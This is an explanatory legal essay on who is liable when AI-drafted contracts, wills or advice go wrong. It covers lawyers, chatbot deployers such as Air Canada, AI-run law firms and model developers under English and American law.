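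The drafters reason that AI is a tool, and that courts already ask whether a competent professional would have used a particular tool. A well-known American precedent is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the east coast. Their crews had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The American Bar Association's committee was more tentative in Opinion 512, calling it conceivable that lawyers would eventually need AI to do some tasks competently.

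A&O Shearman's lawyers object that if several tools can do a job properly, the professional should choose between them. They think the radiologist example suggests that liability is likely only where the tool could have made a major difference, though they concede that some of the drafters' other examples involve smaller differences. Cripps' *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI* similarly argues that professionals are unlikely to be negligent merely because AI existed and they did not use it.

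The solicitor example is also weaker support than it looks. It concerns a failure to advise the client about a tool, and under the rules of the courts in question, the parties are already meant to discuss document-review software. It does not show that a solicitor must draft contracts with AI.

Another objection is that using AI may not be reasonable in a particular case, even if it does better on average. A lawyer may have information about the deal that the tool lacks, or may have no secure way to give it confidential papers. Jonathan Goldsmith, a member of the Law Society's council, wants the profession to discuss whether solicitors should be free to refuse to use AI because of its harms to the public, including damage to mental health and dependence on foreign systems.

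These objections are persuasive against a general duty to draft with AI, since lawyers still produce drafts about as reliable as those of many tools. They are weaker against a duty to run a finished contract through a checking tool. In the LegalBenchmarks.ai test, specialised tools usually warned of high legal risks, while the lawyers never did. If such a check takes minutes and most commercial lawyers come to use one, leaving it out will be difficult to defend.

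A client would still have to prove that the tool would have caught the error. The parties could test this by running the contract through the tool, but they would need the version available at the time, and a language model may give a different answer on each run.

The title of Vos's *Damned if you do and damned if you don't* (2024), a lecture to professional negligence barristers, sums up many lawyers' worry about these two duties. A lawyer can satisfy both by using the tool and reviewing its output, but this is harder when the lawyer disagrees with that output. A lawyer who dismisses an AI's warning about a cap may have good reasons, but if the warning was right, the client can use it as evidence that the lawyer knew of the problem.

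### Causation: a 60% chance of a better contract

To recover, the design firm must also show what would have happened if the lawyer had done the job properly. It can easily show that it would have proposed the corrected clause, since it had asked for a cap on its total liability. But the clause would have helped only if the client had accepted it. Suppose the evidence suggests a 60% chance of that. The mistake cost the firm $360,000 if the client would have accepted and nothing otherwise.

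In California the firm recovers the full $360,000. The rule comes from *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), in which a couple who had founded an audiobook company left it under an agreement their lawyer had negotiated, then claimed that a careful lawyer would have obtained better terms. The Court of Appeal held that they did not have to prove they would have done better without the lawyer's negligence, but the California Supreme Court disagreed. Clients who sue over a deal must prove that, more likely than not, they would otherwise have had a better deal or been better off with none. They can use circumstantial evidence and do not need the other side to admit that it would have agreed. A 60% chance of a better deal meets this test, and the court then treats that deal as certain.

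In England the firm recovers $216,000, which is 60% of $360,000. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), solicitors failed to warn a company buying businesses from another retail group that it was losing protection against liabilities on old leases. The company could have got better protection only if the seller agreed. The Court of Appeal held that the company had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it would have asked for the protection. It then had to show only a real or substantial chance that the seller would have agreed, and the size of that chance determined the damages.

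The results differ because the two courts define the loss differently. In California the loss is the better contract, which the firm either would or would not have obtained. In England the loss is the chance to negotiate for that contract. The firm certainly lost that chance, and it had value even though success was uncertain. English judges use percentages for what an independent third party would have done, but not for the claimant's own decisions, which the claimant is in a position to prove.

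Ten identical firms would have lost $2.16 million between them, because only six would have got the cap. English courts would award them that amount in total, though no firm would receive what it had actually lost. California courts would award $3.6 million. If the chance of getting the cap were 40%, the ten would have lost $1.44 million. English courts would again award the right total, and California courts would award nothing.

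The English method can also account for compromise. Suppose there was a further 20% chance that the client would have refused a cap equal to the fee but accepted one of $100,000. That cap would have saved the firm $300,000, so a court could add 20% of that, or $60,000, for a total award of $276,000.

The firm does not have to explain why the AI wrote the wrong clause. The UKJT expects the opacity of AI systems to make causation hard to prove in some cases, but here the breach is the lawyer's failure to notice the clause, which anyone can read. Records of the lawyer's work will still matter. Gatehouse Chambers advises lawyers who bring these claims to ask for the AI prompts and outputs, which ran to 59 pages in *Cork v Smith*. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT thinks a court may draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep relevant records.

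The lawyer might argue that the firm caused its own loss by breaking the contract. That argument should fail, because a liability cap exists to protect a party that breaks its contract.

### Damage and delay

A negligence claim requires loss as well as carelessness. Pinsent Masons' client in *Cork v Smith* suffered only a short delay, and the firm agreed to pay the extra costs, which left the client with little to sue for.

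A lawyer may also argue that the client could have avoided the loss. For example, if the design firm can get the contract rectified, its claim against the lawyer shrinks to the cost of doing so. However, English courts do not generally expect a client to bring difficult or risky litigation against someone else to reduce the damages a negligent solicitor owes.

Errors in contracts can stay hidden for years. In England a client normally has six years from the breach to sue in contract. The client can bring a negligence claim later, within three years of when they knew or should have known the key facts, but not more than 15 years after the negligent act. In California a client has one year from discovery and at most four years from the error, although time does not run until they suffer actual injury.

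### Who besides the client can sue

A failed will is a special problem because the client is dead and the estate has usually lost nothing. A daughter who should have inherited the house has lost a great deal, but she never hired the lawyer and may not have known there was one.

In *Lucas v. Hamm* (1961), a lawyer had drafted a will containing a trust that arguably broke the rule against perpetuities, an old restriction on how long property can be tied up. The beneficiaries settled with the relatives who challenged the trust, received $75,000 less than the will provided, and sued the lawyer. The California Supreme Court held that a lawyer can owe a duty to the people a will is meant to benefit. But it ruled for the lawyer because the perpetuities rule was so difficult that a competent lawyer could have made the same mistake. That excuse would be less convincing today if an inexpensive AI tool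 would reliably have spotted the problem.

In England the main case is *White v Jones* (1995). A father cut his two daughters out of his will after a quarrel, then reconciled with them and asked his solicitors for a new will leaving them £9,000 each. The solicitors delayed, and he died before signing one. By three votes to two, the House of Lords held the solicitors liable to the daughters. Otherwise only the estate would have had a claim, even though the daughters alone had suffered a loss. The daughters did not have to show that they had relied on the solicitors, an important exception to the usual rules on careless advice.

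The duty can include formalities. In *Ross v Caunters* (1979), solicitors sent a client his will to sign without warning him that a beneficiary's spouse should not witness it. A beneficiary's husband did, so she lost her gift, and the solicitors had to compensate her. A solicitor who sends out an AI-written will with incomplete signing instructions runs the same risk. But if the AI misinterpreted the client's instructions, a disappointed beneficiary may have to try to rectify the will before suing the solicitor. In *Walker v Medlicott* (1998), the Court of Appeal rejected a beneficiary's claim partly because he had not done so.

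American states disagree about whether beneficiaries can sue the lawyer who drafted a will. Texas does not let them, and New York generally does not unless there was fraud or something similar, though both allow some claims by the estate. Germany's highest civil court allowed a daughter's claim in 1965, reasoning that her father's contract with his lawyer was meant to protect her.

The other party to a contract is much less likely than the client to succeed in a negligence claim against the lawyer. In *NRAM v Steel* (2018), a borrower's solicitor wrongly told a lender that the whole loan was being repaid, and the lender gave up its security without checking its own file. The UK Supreme Court held that the solicitor owed the lender no duty, because the lender could not reasonably rely on her statement without checking it. A company that accepts the opposing lawyer's AI-written summary of a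 contract would face the same difficulty.

### How far a lawyer can disclaim

American lawyers mostly cannot ask clients to accept the risk of errors, as software companies can ask their customers to do. Rule 1.8(h) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, bars a lawyer from agreeing with a client in advance to limit malpractice liability unless an independent lawyer represents the client in making that agreement. California and New York do not allow it even then. Telling the design firm that the lawyer uses AI and that AI makes mistakes may be good practice, but it does not remove the lawyer's liability for approving the wrong cap.

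English solicitors can limit their liability, but not below the minimum insurance that the SRA requires them to carry. The minimum is £3 million per claim for firms that are companies or limited liability partnerships and £2 million for most others. The design firm's loss is far below either figure, so its solicitor could not cap liability for it. A cap above the minimum must still satisfy general legislation on unfair terms. German lawyers also cannot limit their liability below a minimum linked to insurance, and the conditions are stricter if they do so in standard terms.

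Lawyers have more freedom to narrow the job itself. In *Minkin v Landsberg* (2015), a woman had agreed a financial settlement with her former husband and hired a solicitor only to put it into a form the court would approve. She later regretted the settlement and sued the solicitor. The Court of Appeal held that the solicitor had no duty to advise her on whether it was a good deal. American ethics rules also let lawyers limit an engagement if the limits are reasonable and the client gives informed consent.

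This matters for people who draft with AI and then pay a lawyer for a quick review. If the design firm asked only whether its contract was legally binding, the lawyer could truthfully answer yes, and the firm might have no claim over the cap. But the lawyer would need to have made clear that the review was limited to that question, and English courts still expect a solicitor to mention an obvious danger they notice while doing the work.

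### Malpractice suits over AI errors

As of December 2026, no reported judgment in the United States or England appears to have ordered a lawyer to pay a client damages for an error in an AI-drafted contract, will or piece of advice. Faegre Drinker's *Gen AI and Legal Malpractice* (2025) says that malpractice claims involving AI are becoming more common, but its summary does not identify any.

Courts and regulators have dealt with many lawyers over AI-invented citations, but those cases do not decide what a lawyer owes a client. In February 2026 California's State Bar Court recommended suspending a lawyer for a year after finding that he had acted "recklessly and with gross negligence", according to a case list from the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports on a Cleveland lawyer who owes more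 than $647,000 in judgments. Those judgments cover neglect of clients' cases and incompetent work more broadly, so the figure does not measure the harm AI caused.

Some clients have lost enough to make a malpractice claim plausible. The New York State Bar Association describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a federal judge entered judgment against a defendant because its lawyer kept filing false citations. In *Ibach v. Stewart*, the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an appeal for similar reasons. To win full damages in most American states, these clients would have to prove that a careful lawyer would have won the original case, since a client whose case was hopeless anyway lost little through the lawyer's errors.

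Several factors probably explain the shortage of judgments. Opponents and judges often catch an invented case within weeks, before it does the client much harm, while a bad clause may do no harm until a dispute years later. Lawyers and their insurers settle many claims privately. A client may also never learn that AI was involved, and can claim that the lawyer approved the wrong cap in a contract without mentioning AI. Some ordinary malpractice claims may therefore already stem from AI errors.

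### Can the lawyer recover from the AI vendor?

A lawyer who has paid the design firm may want the AI vendor to share the cost. If the lawyer had bought the tool, the most direct route would be to sue the vendor for breach of contract, though vendors' terms usually limit such claims severely. In the example, the firm bought the service, so the lawyer has no contract with the vendor.

The other route in England is the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets a person who is liable for damage recover a fair share from anyone else liable for the same damage. The lawyer can therefore recover from the vendor only if the vendor is also liable to the client. A vendor that sold its tool only to the lawyer has no contract with the client, so the client's claim against it would again face the problem of pure economic loss. American rules on contribution vary, but they also generally require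 the vendor to be liable to the injured person.

Gatehouse Chambers doubts that Pinsent Masons could have recovered its loss from its AI supplier if the client had sued the firm. The junior lawyer had disregarded the AI's warning to verify the wording, so the supplier would have blamed the loss on that and on the firm's poor supervision. But Gatehouse thinks a claim could be viable if the facts were only modestly different. It might be enough that the tool gave no warning, or that its maker sold it as having already checked every citation.

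The larger difficulty is that the lawyer's liability and the vendor's tend to arise from different errors. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT's drafters think that the developer of a specialised application may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for a professional to detect. But a lawyer who misses an error that a competent lawyer would also have missed is not negligent, and so has no liability to share with the vendor. If a competent lawyer would have caught the error, as with the design firm's cap, the vendor can argue that it was entitled to expect a proper review. Contribution is most realistic for errors that a careful lawyer should have found but that the vendor knew busy lawyers often miss.

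## The business that offers AI drafting or advice to others

If the design firm never hired a lawyer, it will want to sue the contract service. The service can be liable for breaking its contract with the firm, or for carelessly giving information on which the firm relied, even though it did not build the model and probably nobody on its staff saw the cap before the firm did. A claim for careless information does not require a contract, so people who got a wrong answer from a free chatbot can also bring one.

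### Liability for careless information

The English law of negligent misstatement begins with *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency was booking advertisements at its own risk for a company called Easipower, and it asked, through its bank, whether Easipower could pay. Easipower's bank, Heller, gave a favourable reference, but Easipower then collapsed and the agency lost about £17,000. The agency had no contract with Heller and had paid nothing for the reference. The House of Lords said the agency could still have had a claim if Heller had taken responsibility for the answer. The claim failed because Heller had said it was giving the reference "without responsibility".

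A claimant has to prove that the statement was false, that the defendant made it carelessly and had assumed responsibility for it toward the claimant, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Courts decide whether the defendant assumed responsibility by looking at what it said and did, not at its state of mind.

Blomfield's *When AI Lies* adds the requirements of *Caparo v Dickman* (1990): the loss must be foreseeable, the parties must be sufficiently close, and it must be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty. In *Caparo*, a company that had bought shares in another could not sue that company's auditors over its accounts, because the audit was meant to help existing shareholders supervise the company, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

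The American counterpart is section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. It applies to anyone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of their business, or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest. The supplier is liable for the financial loss of a person who justifiably relies on the information, but only if the supplier meant to guide that person or a limited group that includes them, or knew that the recipient would pass the information on to that person or group.

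Section 552 refers to guiding others "in their business transactions". That wording fits the design firm better than a tenant facing eviction or a father writing a will. States also apply the rule differently; New York, for example, requires a special relationship between the parties.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a business's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page that said the airline would not consider requests after travel.

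Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98 and, a few days later, a return flight for C$845.38. Moffatt then applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away, but Rivers replied that customers had no reason to check one part of the site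 against another.

Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, the Canadian name for negligent misstatement, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, comprising $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were $20 too low because Rivers made two $10 arithmetic errors. He added the two fares up to $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and he miscalculated the cost of a reduced fare.

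*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. The tribunal's rulings do not bind any court, and Rivers decided this small claim on the documents alone. The passenger had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada relied on its published conditions of carriage but never produced them. It also gave no evidence of how the chatbot worked or had been tested, so Rivers found it careless without that information. A better-prepared defendant could rely on its contract terms and contest the claim that it was careless.

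It also helped Moffatt that the question was about the airline's own refund policy. An airline decides that policy, so a passenger can sensibly treat its website as the authority on it, but few businesses are an authority on the law.

### When a chatbot's statement counts as the company's own

England has no equivalent of *Moffatt* yet. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English court has decided whether an AI can make a statement on a person's behalf. Blomfield considers this a deep problem because the rules assume that a human speaks and takes responsibility for the words, and with AI output there may be no such person.

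The UKJT thinks existing English law can address harms caused by AI. In its view, a business can be liable for an AI-generated statement that it adopted, authorised or held out as its own, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). A shop holds out a chatbot as its own by putting it on its website under the shop's name. An employee who reads an AI's answer and emails it to a customer as the company's view has adopted it. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the UKJT thinks a court would probably treat a website chatbot's statements as the business's, because a business may represent that it has authorised the facilities on its site. But someone who merely passes on text as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about its content, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

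A provider that clearly labels output as AI-generated and says that nobody has reviewed it is therefore less likely to count as having made the statement. A&O Shearman points out that the provider may still make implied claims about how it developed or tested the tool, and can be liable if those are false. Awkwardly, under this test, an employee who reviews an answer before sending it can make it the company's own statement, which the company might have avoided by sending it unread with a label.

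The claimant also has to show carelessness, and since an AI cannot be careless, the drafters look at what people did earlier, in designing, testing and deploying the system. This partly answers Blomfield, because a company can take responsibility for a chatbot's answers in general before anyone asks it a question. Claimants must also prove more under this approach than in *Moffatt*. An English passenger might have to show, for example, that the airline never tested its chatbot against its own refund policy. But a wrong answer to such a common question would itself suggest poor testing, and the airline would have the testing records.

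### A shop's chatbot that answers a legal question

Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop's chatbot who has to pay for a broken bed in a rented flat. The chatbot wrongly says that tenants can always buy a new one and deduct the price from the rent. The customer does so and ends up in a dispute with the landlord. The customer would probably lose a claim against the shop, because the shop presented its chatbot as a source of information about furniture and orders, not tenancy law, and relying on it for legal advice is hard to call reasonable.

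The result could change if the same customer asked whether the law allowed her to return a faulty sofa, because that question concerns the shop's own obligations to her, much as the refund question concerned Air Canada's. A letting agent would also be more exposed to liability than the furniture shop if its chatbot gave the answer about the bed, because tenants expect a letting agent to know the rules on rent.

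*New tech old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) advises businesses to tell users that they are talking to an AI, that it may be wrong, and that its views are not the organisation's. This advice does not establish how well such notices work, but they are more convincing when an AI explains tenancy law than when a shop's AI states the shop's own returns policy.

### A paid contract generator

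A company that sells legal documents cannot argue that its customers were foolish to ask it about law. *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026) describes Contend, a British company whose AI assistant explains people's legal rights and helps them prepare documents. The UK government has cited Contend as an example of AI improving access to justice, although it is not a regulated law firm. Its customers can still rely on ordinary contract and negligence law. In the United States, a company that offers an AI document generator may also be accused of practising law without a licence.

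Under English statutes, every contract for services includes a promise that the business will use reasonable care and skill. The Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 adds this promise for business customers, and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 adds it for consumers. Under the 2015 Act, what the company says about its service also becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account. The Act is stricter about digital content, which must be fit for any purpose the consumer made known, however careful the seller was. A consumer who pays for a downloadable will could argue that the digital content rule applies, though a court might decide that the company was providing a service.

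EU law imposes similar standards on digital content and digital services for consumers but excludes legal services, and a document generator could count as either a digital service or a legal service. American courts commonly imply a duty to perform services with care. The stricter American warranties were written for goods, and courts disagree about whether they cover software.

What counts as reasonable care depends on the skill the business claims to have. In *Philips v William Whiteley* (1938), a woman developed an abscess after a jeweller pierced her ears. The court held the jeweller to the standard of a careful jeweller, not that of a surgeon. The provider of a cheap tool that fills in templates can similarly argue that it should not be held to the standard of a lawyer. A company is more likely to be compared with a lawyer if it tells customers they no longer need one.

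A document company may also owe a duty to people who never used its service. In *Esterhuizen v Allied Dunbar* (1998), a financial company that was not a law firm ran a will-writing service. Its representative left a customer with a will and written instructions for signing it, but only one witness signed, so the will was void. The court held the company liable to the people who should have inherited, because written instructions alone were not enough. The daughter whose father's AI-written will lacked a witness could rely on this case. An online service would reply that it never visited the father at home and charged far less, and no court has decided whether that matters.

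### DoNotPay and the promise of a robot lawyer

DoNotPay, an American subscription service, called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, alleged that the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" wrote documents and gave advice as well as a human lawyer, and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* records that the company had promised "ironclad" demand letters and contracts, and had claimed that it could check a small business's website for breaches of federal and state law.

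DoNotPay settled with the FTC without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The commissioners approved the final order 5–0 on 16 January 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement. The order bars it from claiming that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence. Most of the order lasts 20 years.

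The FTC brought the case under section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. It did not have to show that any contract was defective or that any customer had lost money, and the order does not establish either. Customers cannot sue under section 5, so someone whose "ironclad" contract turned out to be worthless would need a claim under contract law, tort or a state consumer statute. The advertisement would be good evidence there of what the company had promised.

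Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 in English law, a business whose false claim persuades someone to sign a contract must pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the claim. This rule would hurt a company in DoNotPay's position, because a business that never tested its product would struggle to prove that.

### Law firms run largely by AI

*Authorising the Algorithm* (San Miguel, 2025) reports that on 6 May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law. The firm uses AI to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court in England and Wales. The SRA said that named solicitors at the firm are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. The firm must carry the compulsory insurance. The system cannot suggest case law and takes no step without the client's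 approval.

Garfield's co-founder Philip Young told Thomas (*Future of law*, 2026) that a rules-based program controls the language model and that a lawyer checks the documents before they go out. Young added that the lawyers rarely change anything and that human review may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". *AI Law Firm Scores UK Courtroom First* (Borman, June 2026) reported what others were billing as an AI lawyer's first courtroom win.

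Garfield's clients have much the same rights as any solicitor's clients. Individuals and very small businesses can also complain to the Legal Ombudsman, which can award up to £50,000 without a court case, but customers of an unregulated generator cannot. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that other law firms can use Garfield under their own names. Those firms would then owe their clients the usual duties. In August 2026 the regulator issued a warning notice about AI in law firms. The notice focused on hallucinations and confidentiality, according to Cox (2026) in *‘Shocked it has taken them so long’*.

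It is harder to judge whether a firm took enough care when no lawyer made the decision. Suppose Garfield tested its system thoroughly, but the system once put the wrong amount of interest in a claim, a mistake no competent solicitor would make. If the court looks only at design and testing, the firm was careful and the client gets nothing, though the same client would have won against a human solicitor. A court is unlikely to accept that defence from a firm whose solicitors have taken responsibility for all its output. It would more likely ask whether a competent solicitor could have sent the document.

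LawFairy, another firm the SRA has authorised, presents less of a problem. Rose (2026) explains in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* that fixed rules decide its legal conclusions and that generative AI only supports the interface, although Thomas describes the firm as working entirely through AI. If a rule is wrong, an expert can find it and ask whether whoever wrote it was careless. LawFairy assesses immigration cases for £149. If clients want a lawyer, it refers them to separate solicitors, who are responsible for their own work.

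Newer firms emphasize their lawyers more. Conclusive Legal opened on 24 November 2026 with fixed-price litigation and document reviews. It calls itself "human first" in Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026).

Thomas wrote in April 2026 that no other country had followed the SRA in authorising such firms. The nearest American equivalents are in Arizona and Utah, which have relaxed their rules on who can own a legal business. Since 2021 Arizona has licensed law firms with non-lawyer owners, and the AI company Eudia opened one there in 2025. These firms still practise through licensed lawyers, so a client whose contract was badly drafted by one has an ordinary malpractice claim.

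### Blaming the model

In the UKJT's view, a deployer that owes a non-delegable duty cannot avoid liability by arguing that the mistake was the model's and that it chose the model carefully. In the UKJT's example, a hospital trust buys an AI diagnostic tool that harms a patient. A&O Shearman reports that the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust took on.

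The leading case is *Woodland v Essex* (2013), in which a ten-year-old suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractor's negligence. It limited this liability to cases where the injured person is vulnerable or dependent, is in the defendant's care, and has no control over how the defendant does its job. The contractor must also have been careless in doing part of that job. This last condition fits AI imperfectly, because a tool can fail even when nobody was careless in building it. It is unclear whether the defendant would then be liable.

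This duty probably does not help the design firm, because the firm is not in the contract service's care. But the firm may not need it, because a business that promises to provide a service with reasonable care generally remains liable if a subcontractor does the work carelessly. If the developer carelessly supplied a faulty model, the service could not avoid liability to the firm just by blaming the developer.

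### What the contract service owes the design firm

The firm's simplest claim is that the service broke its implied promise to use reasonable care and skill. One bad clause does not prove carelessness, so the firm would ask how the service tested its drafting and whether it compared each draft with the customer's instructions. A careful provider would have known from tests like Narayanan and Singh's that caps needed extra checks. If the service had switched to a cheaper model without repeating its tests, the firm's case would be strong.

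Negligent misstatement is harder to establish, because a clause that caps only indirect loss is not a false statement. But many services explain their drafts, and if this one had added a note saying "your total liability is limited to your fee", the note would have been false, and a customer without legal training could reasonably have relied on it. English law can also impose a duty of care on someone who takes responsibility for a task, a principle the House of Lords confirmed in *Henderson v Merrett* (1994), so the firm could sue in negligence over the badly drafted clause itself. In many American states, the economic loss rule would probably limit the firm to its contract claim.

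How much the firm recovers in England depends on what the service promised. With the same 60% chance that the client would have accepted the cap, the lost chance is worth $216,000. If the service had guaranteed that the clause would cap all liability, it would owe the full amount. If it had promised only reasonable care, it might owe nothing, provided it had tested its product properly. If it had been careless, and a judge found the firm one-third to blame for not studying the clause, it would owe $144,000. Each figure assumes that the service's terms do not validly exclude or limit the claim.

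## The model developer: supplier of a product, a service or speech

If the contract service goes out of business, the design firm may try to sue the company that built the model. The two have no contract, so the firm needs a claim in tort, and its options depend on how a court classifies what the developer supplies. If it is a product, the developer may be strictly liable for a defect. If it is a service, the firm has to prove carelessness. If it is speech, an American developer can also try to invoke the First Amendment, which protects free expression, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute that shields websites from liability for what other people post.

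The classification also affects what the firm has to prove. To prove negligence, the firm must show what a careful developer would have done differently, and the developer holds most of the evidence about training and testing. Under strict liability, the firm can focus on the product itself, although many American states also require proof that a safer design was feasible.

### Faulty information before chatbots

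American courts were classifying faulty information long before chatbots existed. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms ate a poisonous kind, needed liver transplants and sued the book's American publisher. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that product liability law covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. The judges worried that strict liability for ideas would deter people from publishing them.

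The court in *Winter* also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check a book's accuracy unless it takes on that task. That part of the ruling fits AI less well, because Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, whereas a developer trains the system that composes the text.

The same court had treated flight charts as products in two cases involving Jeppesen, a publisher that turned government data into landing charts for pilots. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from a fatal crash near Las Vegas. The chart showed two views of the approach as if they were on the same scale, though the scales differed by a factor of five, and the court agreed that this was a defect. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the mistake was in the government's own landing procedure, but Jeppesen was still liable for a chart based on it.

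The judges in *Winter* explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might also be more like a compass when it fails to produce its intended result.

A user applies an AI-drafted contract directly, as a pilot does a chart, but the contract consists of words, and deciding whether they are defective means judging their content. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), the federal appeals court in New York treated charts as products because Jeppesen mass-produced them, and contrasted them with plans drawn up for an individual client. AI drafting resembles both, because the developer sells the same model to everyone but the model writes each contract for one customer.

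People died or suffered serious injury in all these cases. *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987) is closer to the design firm's position. A subscriber to an early online news service lost money on an investment after a report didn't say that its prices were in Canadian dollars. A New York court held that the company owed him no more than a newspaper owes its readers. A chatbot user could reply that the model wrote an answer to that user's question, while a newspaper gives all its readers the same article.

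### Is a chatbot a product?

The main American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old boy killed himself after long conversations with a companion chatbot, and his mother sued the company. The company argued that its app was a service, relying on the common view that software is not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the product liability claims to proceed. As McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain, she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

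Lawyers disagree about how much this resolved. McWaters and Stubblefield think the judge accepted that the app was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue. McGuireWoods, a law firm, notes that Character.AI agreed to settle the case in January 2026.

The judge's distinction would hurt the design firm because its complaint is about the wording of a clause. To benefit from *Garcia*, the firm would have to identify a fault in the software, such as the lack of a step that compares a draft with the user's instructions. That description could be accurate, especially if the developer had removed such a check to save money. But a lawyer could describe almost any wrong answer as a missing check, and if courts accepted that, the distinction between the app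 and its expressions would mean very little.

More rulings are likely to come from California. In February 2026 a Superior Court judge there coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In one suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, which is a standard test for a defective product. Despite the name of the proceedings, coordinating the cases does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

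Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI denied liability before a Florida federal court in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Bills pending in the United States would settle the question of developer liability by statute.

### Free speech and Section 230

A developer can argue that a model's output is the company's own speech, or that users have a right to receive it. In *Garcia*, the judge let the company raise its users' rights but was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech. She left the question open, so the title *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) overstates her decision.

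Even if a contract draft is speech, the First Amendment probably does not prevent a negligence claim over it. A lawyer's advice is also speech, but in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the US Supreme Court described malpractice claims as a traditional form of state regulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), Justice Byron White distinguished publishers who address the public from professionals who personally handle a client's affairs. A model that drafts from one customer's instructions looks more like the professional, although its developer can argue that it never agreed to act for anyone.

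Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It protects a forum that hosts a stranger's bad legal advice. But it does not cover material that the service created, even in part, and a model generates its own sentences. A developer could reply that the content came from the user's prompt and the people who wrote the training data. That argument is more plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page than when it writes a new liability cap.

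The two defences also conflict, because the more a developer insists that the output is its own protected speech, the harder it is to argue that somebody else provided it.

Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have mostly rejected Section 230 as a defense for chatbots. The Regional Court of Munich reached a comparable conclusion under German law, according to a story on Techdirt's *liability* page. It issued a temporary injunction against Google, whose AI search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content because they drew connections that appeared in none of the linked sources.

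Section 230 has also become less useful for ending American lawsuits early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects this defence. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms...* (Cope, 2026) criticises the ruling for its effect on websites that host users' posts. An AI developer whose defence was rejected might likewise have to pay for a full trial before an appeal court considered it, which gives the developer a reason to settle.

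Defamation suits have tested how courts handle false AI statements. OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in Georgia in 2025. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue his suit against Google, whose Bard chatbot had allegedly accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she based her decision on ordinary defamation precedents and left the novel questions for later.

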